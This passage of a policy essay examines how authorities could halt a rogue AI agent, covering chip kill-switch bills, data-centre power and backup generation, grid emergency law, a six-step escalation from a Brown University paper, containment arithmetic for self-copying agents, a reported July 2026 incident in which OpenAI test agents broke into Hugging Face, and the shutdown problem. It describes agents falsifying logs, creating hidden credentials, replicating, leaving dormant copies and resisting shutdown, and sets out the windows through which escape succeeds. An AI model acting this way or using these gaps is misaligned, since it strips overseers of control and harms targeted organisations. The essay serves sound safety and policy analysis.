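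An earlier version would also have ordered a study of extra controls that could slow a chip down or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June, says that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch. This clause is narrower than the prohibition the Action Fund describes, because it doesn't forbid chip makers to add one.

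The chip industry has objected even to the location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

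The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that it was in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress expected to pass within days. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to block sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not cover chips running an agent in an American data centre.

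## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

Chips in an American data centre don't need a licence to run, but they do need electricity. Cutting the power works well on a single computer. It is harder to do in a data centre because the owner has batteries and generators that keep it running when the grid supply fails.

### From the substation to the chips

Suppose the workshop's rented server stands in a colocation data centre, where an operator supplies space, cooling and electricity to many tenants who bring their own computers. One tenant is the cloud company that rents the server to the workshop. Electricity reaches the server in stages:

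1. A high-voltage line brings power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage.
2. Power enters the building through switchgear, a set of heavy switches and circuit breakers that can connect the site to the grid or to its own generators.
3. It passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains a battery or a spinning flywheel and takes over the moment the grid voltage falters.
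4. Cables carry it to the racks, which are the cabinets that hold the servers.
5. A power unit inside each server converts it to the low voltage that the chips use.

Somebody can break the circuit at any of these stages, with very different results.

| Where the break is | Who can open it | What happens to the workshop's server |
|---|---|---|
| The line or substation | The electricity company | It keeps running on backup power, though neighbours on the same line may go dark |
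| The site's main switchgear | The data centre operator | It keeps running on backup power |
| The generators | The data centre operator | It runs on the grid, or on batteries for a short time if the grid is off too |
| The output of a central UPS | The data centre operator | It stops at once, along with everything else on that UPS |
| The rack | The operator or the tenant | It stops at once, along with the rest of the rack |
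| The server | The cloud company, often remotely | It stops at once, and nothing else does |

The electricity company can cut power only at the line or the substation, and the server then keeps running on batteries. To stop the server immediately, the circuit has to be broken inside the building, between the batteries and the server. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires and electric shocks, that disconnects all power, including the batteries. An official who wants a fast stop therefore needs the operator's help or people inside the building.

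### Batteries, diesel and private power plants

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes three common kinds of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). The first is a central unit that typically supplies 2–5 megawatts (MW) from a bank of batteries. The second is a smaller unit of 3–4 kilowatts installed in the racks, so a server may keep running for a while after someone cuts the supply to its rack. The third uses a flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

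The batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or to start a generator. After that, the site can run for as long as it has fuel. For example, a 50 MW site might have ten minutes of battery power and 48 hours of diesel, which is roughly 650,000 litres at about 270 litres per megawatt-hour. If the electricity company cuts the supply at noon on Monday, the generators take over long before the batteries are empty and can run until noon on Wednesday, or longer if tankers deliver more diesel.

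The operator can also make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of the building. If only 1 MW of equipment stays on, the same tanks last about 100 days. Gottlieb writes in *Data Centers and Outages* that some sites may plan to stay open for as long as six months during an outage. A personal newsletter is weak evidence for that figure, but six months isn't absurd for a small part of a site or for a site with regular fuel deliveries.

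Some data centres will hardly need the grid. On-site generation is moving from backup to permanent supply, according to *Power First*, an industry conference report (Vincent, 2026). Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI, has proposed a power plant for its site at Abilene, Texas. NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* puts the plant's likely emissions at more than 7.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as two million cars emit.

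If a data centre draws its power directly from a private gas plant, an order to the electricity company might achieve nothing, and the authorities would have to stop the plant or its gas supply. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recommends prohibiting data centres from connecting directly to private gas or nuclear generation. A ban would also make cutting grid power more useful as a control on AI, although data centres would still have their diesel generators.

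### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and three recent accidents there show what happens when many of them stop drawing power at the same time.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment tried to re-energise the line three times from each end, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault the local voltage fell to 25–40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second. Computers are sensitive to such dips, and many of the data centres had controls that counted them. A typical control moved the site to backup power after three dips in a minute, and left it there until somebody switched it back by hand.

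The data centres' own controls disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, and NERC found that the electricity company's equipment had disconnected none of it. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once* reports that 60 sites were involved. The event tested backup power on a large scale, and it suggests that cutting the grid supply to all 60 would have left most of their computers working through the evening.

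A second event, in February 2025, cut demand by 1,800 MW. Losing that much is like a large nuclear plant starting up without warning, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. For a moment, power stations produce more than customers use, which raises the voltage and the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America. If either rises too far, equipment disconnects to protect itself and the disturbance can spread.

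The third event was the largest that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee, describes how a line fault caused data centres to switch about 3,800 MW of demand to backup power, nearly 4% of the demand in PJM's region. Almost 3,000 MW switched in the first half-minute. The resulting high voltage then caused more data centres to switch to their generators. Grid frequency reached 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in 2024. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

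None of the three caused a blackout. A deliberate cut would also be easier to manage, because the grid operator could reduce generation beforehand. Disconnecting one 100 MW building would remove about 2.6% of the demand that the grid lost that morning. Grid stability is a serious objection to cutting off a whole cluster of data centres without notice, but a weak one to cutting off a single site. NERC warns that reconnecting too much demand too quickly can unbalance the grid in the other direction, so restoring a large site also takes care.

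Regulators are now trying to keep data centres connected through brief faults. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026) reports that PJM proposed new connection requirements in September. NERC must file its first standards for such sites by 31 December 2026, and expects to add minimum requirements for staying connected during voltage dips in 2027. These rules concern accidental disconnection and wouldn't shorten the time a site can run on diesel after its power is cut deliberately.

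### Six rungs before the plug

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines when US authorities would want to cut an AI system's power and whether they could. It covers loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. It leaves out ordinary failures and deliberate misuse because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

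Colgan and colleagues place the power cut last in a series of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
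| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | There are many routes to block, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
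| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and cases where agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

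They give four reasons why the authorities might reach the sixth rung. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. People may also not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all four would occur together only once in 10,000 cases. But a capable agent trying to stay on would aim for all four, and could bring them about by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, falsifying the monitoring data and breaking into the systems that would carry the shutdown order.

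### A moderately dangerous agent in a known building

Colgan and colleagues base their case on a threat smaller than one to civilisation, because officials facing a threat that large might simply disregard the legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI company's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased equipment in a colocation data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the AI company no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on, so the third rung is missing from the start.

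Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and electricity companies. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody then has a complete list of what it can reach, so the second rung fails too. The agent starts extracting payments, which it presents as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders do. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

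That leaves the operator of the building, who could switch off the firm's racks in minutes. But the firm, a paying tenant, insists that everything is normal and offers logs as proof, while outsiders demand that the operator cut it off. If the outsiders are wrong, the firm may sue. A court order would settle the matter but takes time. Cutting the network instead of the power means finding every connection in and out of the leased equipment, including any shared with another tenant.

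The scenario is plausible up to this point, but it depends on the agent being unable to re-establish itself quickly elsewhere, as Colgan and colleagues openly state. That condition is a little hard to reconcile with the agent's access to several hundred organisations' computers, though it is more believable if the model needs specialised hardware that few of the victims own.

According to the paper, an order to cut the power could fail in five ways, including difficulty in physically locating the agent, backup power that keeps the site running, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions would act. Locating the agent is difficult because running a model takes far less computing than training one. More buildings could therefore run an agent than could have trained it, and they are smaller and less conspicuous.

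Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They consider going through the courts the realistic option if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, and call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Their analysis covers only the United States. A UK proposal deals specifically with data-centre shutdown.

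The delay could decide whether cutting the power works. Heatmap News covered the paper in *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), which notes that a rogue agent might copy itself elsewhere while the authorities were still obtaining a court order. The article adds that electricity law doesn't anticipate an industrial site suddenly needing to be disconnected because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

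### Emergency powers for a shortage of electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Secretary of Energy issue temporary emergency orders to companies that generate and deliver electricity. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes this authority as designed for wartime and sudden emergencies, and reports that the second Trump administration has used it to stop electricity companies from retiring old coal plants.

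Several of the 2026 orders concern data centres directly. In January, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the department authorised PJM to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators as a last resort before emergency power cuts, or during them. In a May application, PJM asked for the order to let electricity companies disconnect data centres from the grid, which sounds much closer to a kill switch. The purpose was to make the sites switch automatically to their own generators, which would keep the servers running and free up power for everyone else.

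The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* shows the kind of emergency the law is meant for. It cites a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or power stations, "and other causes". A government lawyer might try to stretch the last phrase to cover a dangerous AI system. Officials have already stretched the statute to keep coal plants open, but that use concerned the supply of electricity. An order to cut off one customer's power because of what it was computing would be new, and the data centre's owner would probably challenge it in court immediately.

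The federal government also shares authority over the grid with the states. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to curtail large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC said the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM and other operators were still filing new proposals in November, some of them on making large customers' demand more flexible. If the authorities can't yet agree who may curtail a data centre during a routine power shortage, they are unlikely to settle the question within hours during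 an unprecedented AI emergency.

### Texas's power to disconnect large users

Texas has gone further than most places in preparing to cut power to data centres. *S.B. No. 6*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, creates three arrangements for the state's main grid, which ERCOT runs.

**Compulsory cuts.** Electricity companies must have a procedure for cutting the demand of large customers that connect at transmission voltage, and must install any equipment the procedure requires before the customer joins the grid. They can use the procedure during "firm load shed", when the grid operator is so short of power that it has to cut off customers who expect an uninterrupted supply. The company must confer with the customer where feasible to coordinate the cut. The rule applies only to sites connected after 31 December 2025, and exempts certain critical industrial users and natural gas facilities.

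Sites above 75 MW with enough backup generation for at least half of their demand must report that generation to the electricity company. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its other tools, it can have the company direct such a site to run its generators or reduce its demand.

**Paid reductions.** Large customers can bid to reduce their demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

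All three aim to save electricity for other people. Suppose ERCOT needs 100 MW on a hot afternoon and directs a 100 MW data centre to switch to its own generators. Once the site switches, homes keep their air conditioning, as the Texas law intends. But the switch would not stop an agent on one of the site's servers, because every server keeps running.

The notice periods also fit the law's purpose. A day's warning lets an operator reschedule a training run, but it also gives a dangerous agent, or a person protecting it, time to move the agent elsewhere.

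The compulsory cuts still give Texas tested equipment for disconnecting one large customer, which could be useful in an AI emergency. Legislators could allow electricity companies to use it for other reasons. But they would also need a power to stop the generators and a way to deal with older sites, which the rule doesn't cover.

### Large sites are easy to find

Despite these obstacles, there is a reasonable case for using energy to control AI. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that energy is most relevant where dangerous AI work depends on large, concentrated and visible sites that need permission to operate. Its examples include frontier training runs and major facilities for running models.

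Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Many new ones need 100–1,000 MW, about as much as a medium-sized city, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*. They are also clustered. Dominion, the main electricity company in Northern Virginia, told PJM that the data centres in one part of Loudoun County can draw over 4,200 MW. NERC's draft rules would require owners and operators of computing sites to register with it if the sites use 50 MW or more and have high-voltage connections. The authorities would then have a list of the buildings and the companies in charge of them, which is much of what they would need to arrange a shutdown quickly by telephone.

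Regulators could also act before a new site is connected to the grid. The site may wait more than two years for power, and regulators have a good deal of influence over it during that time. They could require the operator to disclose its generators, keep an emergency contact on duty and show that it can switch off one tenant's racks without stopping the rest. Occasional drills would then test whether the contact answers the phone. These requirements seem more promising than cutting the grid supply, because they prepare the operator to cut power inside the building.

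These methods are better suited to training than to agents. An agent that runs on eight servers of 10 kilowatts each uses 80 kilowatts, which is far below NERC's proposed threshold and 0.08% of the capacity of a 100 MW building. Its electricity use would be almost impossible to pick out from outside the building.

### What else goes dark

Cutting power to that 100 MW building would shut down 1,250 times as much equipment as the agent uses. The outage might also take down a hospital's records system, a payroll company's computers and a rival joinery's cloud servers.

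Such a mistake is becoming more harmful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than the infrastructure's operators are learning to protect against the risks. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes AI's rapid spread through government and defence, and calls keeping the computers it runs on working a national security priority. As essential services depend more on a data centre, officials will be more reluctant to turn it off and will want better evidence first.

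*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to switch off data centres that earn them money. It also argues that companies that saw AI models plan to steal their own weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) found reasons to dismiss each incident. Commercial pressure to keep the power on may be weaker in a colocation building, where the operator would lose only one tenant's rent.

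A sudden cut inside the building can also corrupt the logs, as Perez warns. If the electricity company opens the substation breaker instead, backup power gives a cooperative operator hours to copy the logs, move the hospital's work to another building and shut down the agent's racks in order. The agent may keep running during that time, so the operator should disconnect its network cables first.

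In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests mechanical circuit breakers that have no internet connection and cut the power automatically in an emergency, so that neither companies nor governments make the decision. An agent couldn't hack such a breaker remotely. But an isolated breaker has no obvious way of detecting that an agent is attacking a hospital 500 miles away, and any sensor or signal added for this purpose could be attacked or set off by accident. The breaker would also have to sit between the batteries and the servers, so that it cut off battery power too.

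Even a complete power cut to a data centre leaves machines in other buildings running. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI has responded to the Hugging Face incident by working on shutdown procedures that need no human action in severe cases. *Can't we just unplug it?*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls faster ways of shutting down data centres a "minor palliative" against AI systems whose abilities grow quickly.

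Backup power also gives an agent longer to move to other computers. Suppose detection takes six hours, a court order takes two days and the diesel lasts another two. The agent has 102 hours to move. If the operator agrees to switch off the racks as soon as somebody detects the problem, the agent has little more than six hours. An agent that needs a day to copy itself to another company's computers would escape in the first case but not in the second.

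## Copies and systems whose location is unknown

An agent that reaches another company's computers before the power goes off escapes the power cut, and it can escape most other controls the same way. To halt the agent itself, people need to know which machines it is running on and be able to reach all of them. The workshop's owner can do this because her agent is one program on one rented server, and one AI company runs the model. A supplier can close the agent's account without knowing where the agent is, but that protects only that supplier, and the agent can still order varnish from others.

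### Who has the weights

A developer can stop a model everywhere if no one else runs it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any agent program that used those models would have stopped receiving their output, even if a thousand copies of it had been running on servers all over the world.

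A licensed model may run on the customer's own machines, as in the Brown University scenario. The developer then has to either persuade the customer to stop it or go to court, but it at least knows who the customer is. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and nobody has a full list of who did. The developer can remove the file from its website but not from other people's computers.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that people can use and modify openly released models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that the spread of powerful models could make controlling them impossible. They propose restricting the open release of high-risk models and see no technical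 obstacle to this. Developers might instead release models that run only on particular chips, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, but Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest rating for technical readiness.

Open weights also have an advantage in an emergency. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A restriction on open release would need to leave defenders with an alternative. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, but a company would need to arrange such access before an attack.

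An agent is hardest to stop when it runs on machines its operator doesn't know about. It may have rented them with stolen money or broken into them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an agent that uses North Korea's methods of hacking and cryptocurrency theft, places copies of itself in scattered data centres and spends the proceeds on larger projects. Its operator could switch off every machine in the company's records without stopping it. Somani and colleagues report that researchers have found warning signs of autonomous replication in advanced models, but a warning sign in a test is weaker evidence than copies that keep themselves running while people search for them.

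### Many places to hide

If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and one copy needs only eight to run, the training site could run 12,500 copies, and any company with an eight-chip server could host one. Some capable models need even less hardware. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four "sparks", apparently NVIDIA's small desktop computers, were enough to run GLM-5.2. An online comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a search for large buildings might find few of the copies.

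The size of the weights file gives the developer some protection. A one-terabyte file takes about two and a quarter hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that store it to ten megabits per second, copying takes more than nine days, which gives the developer much more time to notice. The limit helps only until the first copy gets out, because the computer that receives it may have no such limit.

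The agent program is usually much smaller than the model's weights and can spread in seconds. But a company that runs the model can cut off every copy of the program at once, so responders need to know early whether they are looking for copies of the program or of the weights.

### If copies double every six hours

A simple calculation shows how quickly responders would have to find copies of the weights. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any current agent can do.

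Suppose the number of running copies doubles every six hours if nobody interferes. One copy becomes 16 after a day and 256 after two. In the example of a slow power cut, the agent had 102 hours, which is enough for 17 doublings, or 131,072 copies, if it could find machines for them all.

If the number of copies doubles every six hours, each copy produces a new one about every 8.7 hours on average (six hours divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2). The interval is longer than six hours because the new copies also make copies. Responders who remove copies reduce the total only if the average copy survives for less than 8.7 hours. If it survives for 8.7 hours, it replaces itself once and the total stays level.

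If responders are equally likely to find any copy at any moment, the expected number after *t* hours is:

starting number × 2^(*t*/6) × e^(−*t*/*L*)

Here *L* is the average survival time in hours. Starting with 100 copies, the results after two days are:

| Average survival of a copy | Copies after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 3,500 |
| 12 hours | About 470 |
| 8.7 hours | About 100 |
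| 6 hours | About 9 |
| 4 hours | Probably none |

The average survival time has to include the copies that nobody finds. Suppose responders remove nine copies in ten after two hours, but the tenth is on a well-hidden machine and lasts 30 days. The average is then about 74 hours, and the number of copies keeps growing. Responders who measured only the copies they had found would calculate an average of two hours and think they were easily containing the system.

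Making copying harder also helps. If the agent has more trouble obtaining machines and its copies double only once a day, responders can keep the total from growing as long as the average copy survives for less than about 35 hours. Growth would also slow as suitable machines ran out, which the formula ignores.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that an agent under containment could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people relax the restrictions. A dormant copy is a file on a disk, so it uses no chips, spends no money and sends no requests that would reveal it. At the growth rate in the example, one copy that restarted would become 100 in about 40 hours. Gruetzemacher therefore treats containment and removing the threat as separate jobs, and argues that responders should finish removing the threat before they lift the restrictions.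 It is much less clear how they would confirm that no copy was left.

### Whose agents were they?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that tracing agents can take a long time, even when they come from a leading AI company that is willing to help.

OpenAI started the cybersecurity tests on 8 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The counts are approximate because a small part of the activity was missing from the data, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were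 often unreliable.

OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. Together with Hugging Face's disclosure, it gives this sequence:

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it didn't know which model was behind it. |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
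| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI revealed unusual activity, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 | The companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. |
| 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. |
| 29 | OpenAI had found another saved version from the same family, and shut it down. |

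It therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, and four from the public disclosure, to find out whose agents they were.

Hugging Face deserves most of the credit for stopping the attack. It closed the security holes, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents had "detected and stopped the activity". However, METR found that many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July and could not establish why, so some of the fall in activity may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face's defences.

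Stopping the attack at Hugging Face didn't stop the agents at their source. From 13 to 19 July, agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face couldn't stop them because it didn't know where they were running.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through fairly ordinary evidence on the day they compared details. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies' contact on 17 July hadn't been enough to make the connection, because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

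OpenAI's monitoring had already picked up suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test but advised that the test could continue. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

This was a comparatively easy case. The models were on OpenAI's servers, and the people who controlled them wanted to stop them and could search the company's records. Even so, OpenAI found another version of the model six days after its staff reported that the shutdown was complete. If the agents had been using an open-weight model on hijacked machines, Hugging Face would have had no company to contact.

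### Registries, customer checks and agent identifiers

Most proposals for finding agents start with the chips they run on. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracking shipments from manufacturers, gathering AI chips into registered data centres and inspecting those sites regularly. They see no technical barrier to tracking shipments or inspecting sites, but consider location tracking built into the chips far from ready. Somani and colleagues also want governments to share more information, including about who has computing power. The Future Society, a policy organisation, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

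With a registry, investigators would know which buildings to contact and whom to ask for, but not which of the thousands of servers inside was running the agent. The registry would also miss smuggled chips and ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues hope that a monitoring scheme could exclude consumer computers, but concede that this might not be possible if dangerous models had already spread or needed little computing power.

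Cloud companies could also check their customers' identities, much as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require such checks, mainly to oversee the large amounts of computing used for the most advanced models. An agent looking for somewhere to run would rent much less, so checks that applied only to big customers would miss it. Barnett and colleagues propose extending strong checks to financial services and online job platforms, where an agent might earn money or hire people. These checks could slow the copying in the example above, although an agent could avoid them by using a stolen account whose owner had already passed.

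Identifiers for agents would help with a different problem, which is finding out whom to contact about an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiers for individual running agents and ways to link an agent to the person or company legally responsible for it. If the workshop's agent ordered hundreds of tins of varnish, the supplier could look up the owner and call her. An agent breaking into the supplier's systems would have good reason to omit its identifier. The supplier could refuse all agents without one, but an agent posing as a human customer might still get through.

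Barnett and colleagues suggest that responders could start tracing a running agent from its internet address. The address may lead to a data centre, or only to a hijacked computer that is relaying messages. They suggest that software that recognises AI-written text could also help, but say that finding a rogue system might be "effectively impossible" if it had spread across personal computers. The remaining options would be drastic, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett and colleagues don't know whether even these would work.

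The least expensive proposals concern how people prepare for and respond to incidents. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set up and practise clear procedures for escalating incidents, and that developers and governments coordinate better across industries and borders. They also point out that nobody has agreed when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Infinite Potential*, by another RAND team (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. The results suggested that officials need rapid analysis and a response plan prepared in advance. Even a modest plan could have helped in July's incident. Each large AI company would have had a security contact on duty, and a victim would have sent all of them the server names,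 accounts and stolen credentials it had found. OpenAI might then have recognised its own server name several days earlier.

### The Conficker precedent

Companies have organised this kind of response before without being ordered to. In November 2008, a worm called Conficker (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many people hadn't installed it. Conficker infected millions of machines around the world, and most of their owners didn't know.

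Every day, each infected computer calculated the same list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's creators needed to register only one of the names to send commands. Security researchers worked out how the worm produced the list. Microsoft, security companies, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates internet names, formed a working group and began registering or blocking the names before the creators could use them.

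The malware's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group then had to get registries around the world to cooperate within weeks, and largely succeeded. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and in April 2009 the creators used this route to install more malicious software on some of them.

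The group greatly restricted the creators' control over the worm but had much less success in removing it. Millions of computers were still infected a year later because cleaning them depended on owners whom the group often couldn't identify or persuade. The equivalent for an agent would be cutting off its instructions without deleting all its copies.

Conficker depended on outside instructions, which the group could block. An agent program that relies on a hosted model has a similar weakness, and the model's provider could exploit it much faster than 100 national registries could. A copy with its own weights can decide what to do next without contacting anyone, so responders would have to find its machine and, if it is abroad, get help from people there. Gruetzemacher argues that containing a system spread across several countries would require either international coordination or violating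 other countries' sovereignty. The Conficker group found willing partners partly because registering a domain name costs a few dollars, but asking a foreign data centre to switch off a paying customer's servers is a much bigger request.

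## Whether an agent has reason to accept being switched off

A copy running on a hidden machine would be a much smaller problem if it shut itself down whenever its owner told it to. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) recounts how Soares and colleagues framed the problem in 2015. They wanted a corrigible agent to obey a stop button, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed.

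Most of the theory concerns agents that choose whichever option scores best against a goal. Here, "prefers" means only that the agent ranks one option above another, whether or not it has feelings.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Suppose the workshop's agent scores one point for every day on which no supply runs out. Nobody has told it to protect itself, but it scores nothing while it is off. If it expects 100 more days of work, and there is a 10% chance that the owner will switch it off for good tomorrow, it will lose ten points on average. Disabling the switch will therefore raise its average score if it loses fewer than ten points by doing so.

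An agent has reason to stay on whether its goal is to make coffee or to find a cure for cancer, because it can't do either once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same intermediate steps to be useful for very different goals. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an unexpected example, in which game-playing agents that learned from curiosity alone avoided dying. They did so even though death only sent them back to the start, because by then the start was too familiar to be interesting.

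*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument. An agent moves around a small environment in which one state is permanent shutdown. Entering that state rules out reaching any other, so the agent avoids it unless its goal favours being off over everything else it could reach. If there are ten possible end states and a randomly chosen goal is equally likely to favour any of them, it has only a one-in-ten chance of favouring shutdown.

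Thorstad objects that training doesn't produce goals at random. He is responding to a related result by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, however strangely that goal treats new situations. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might easily steal an albino snake. Real models generalise much better than that. Agents can also have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. If training had taught the workshop's agent to count tampering with its switch as a loss of 1,000 points, it would not tamper to save ten points.

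The argument identifies a pressure towards staying on but doesn't show how strong it is in any particular model. Developers still have to overcome that pressure, because being good at its job gives an agent no reason to welcome being switched off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for conditions under which an agent would do better by leaving its switch alone. They imagine an agent whose goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but which is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *u* to her, and it has three options:

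- It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth *u*.
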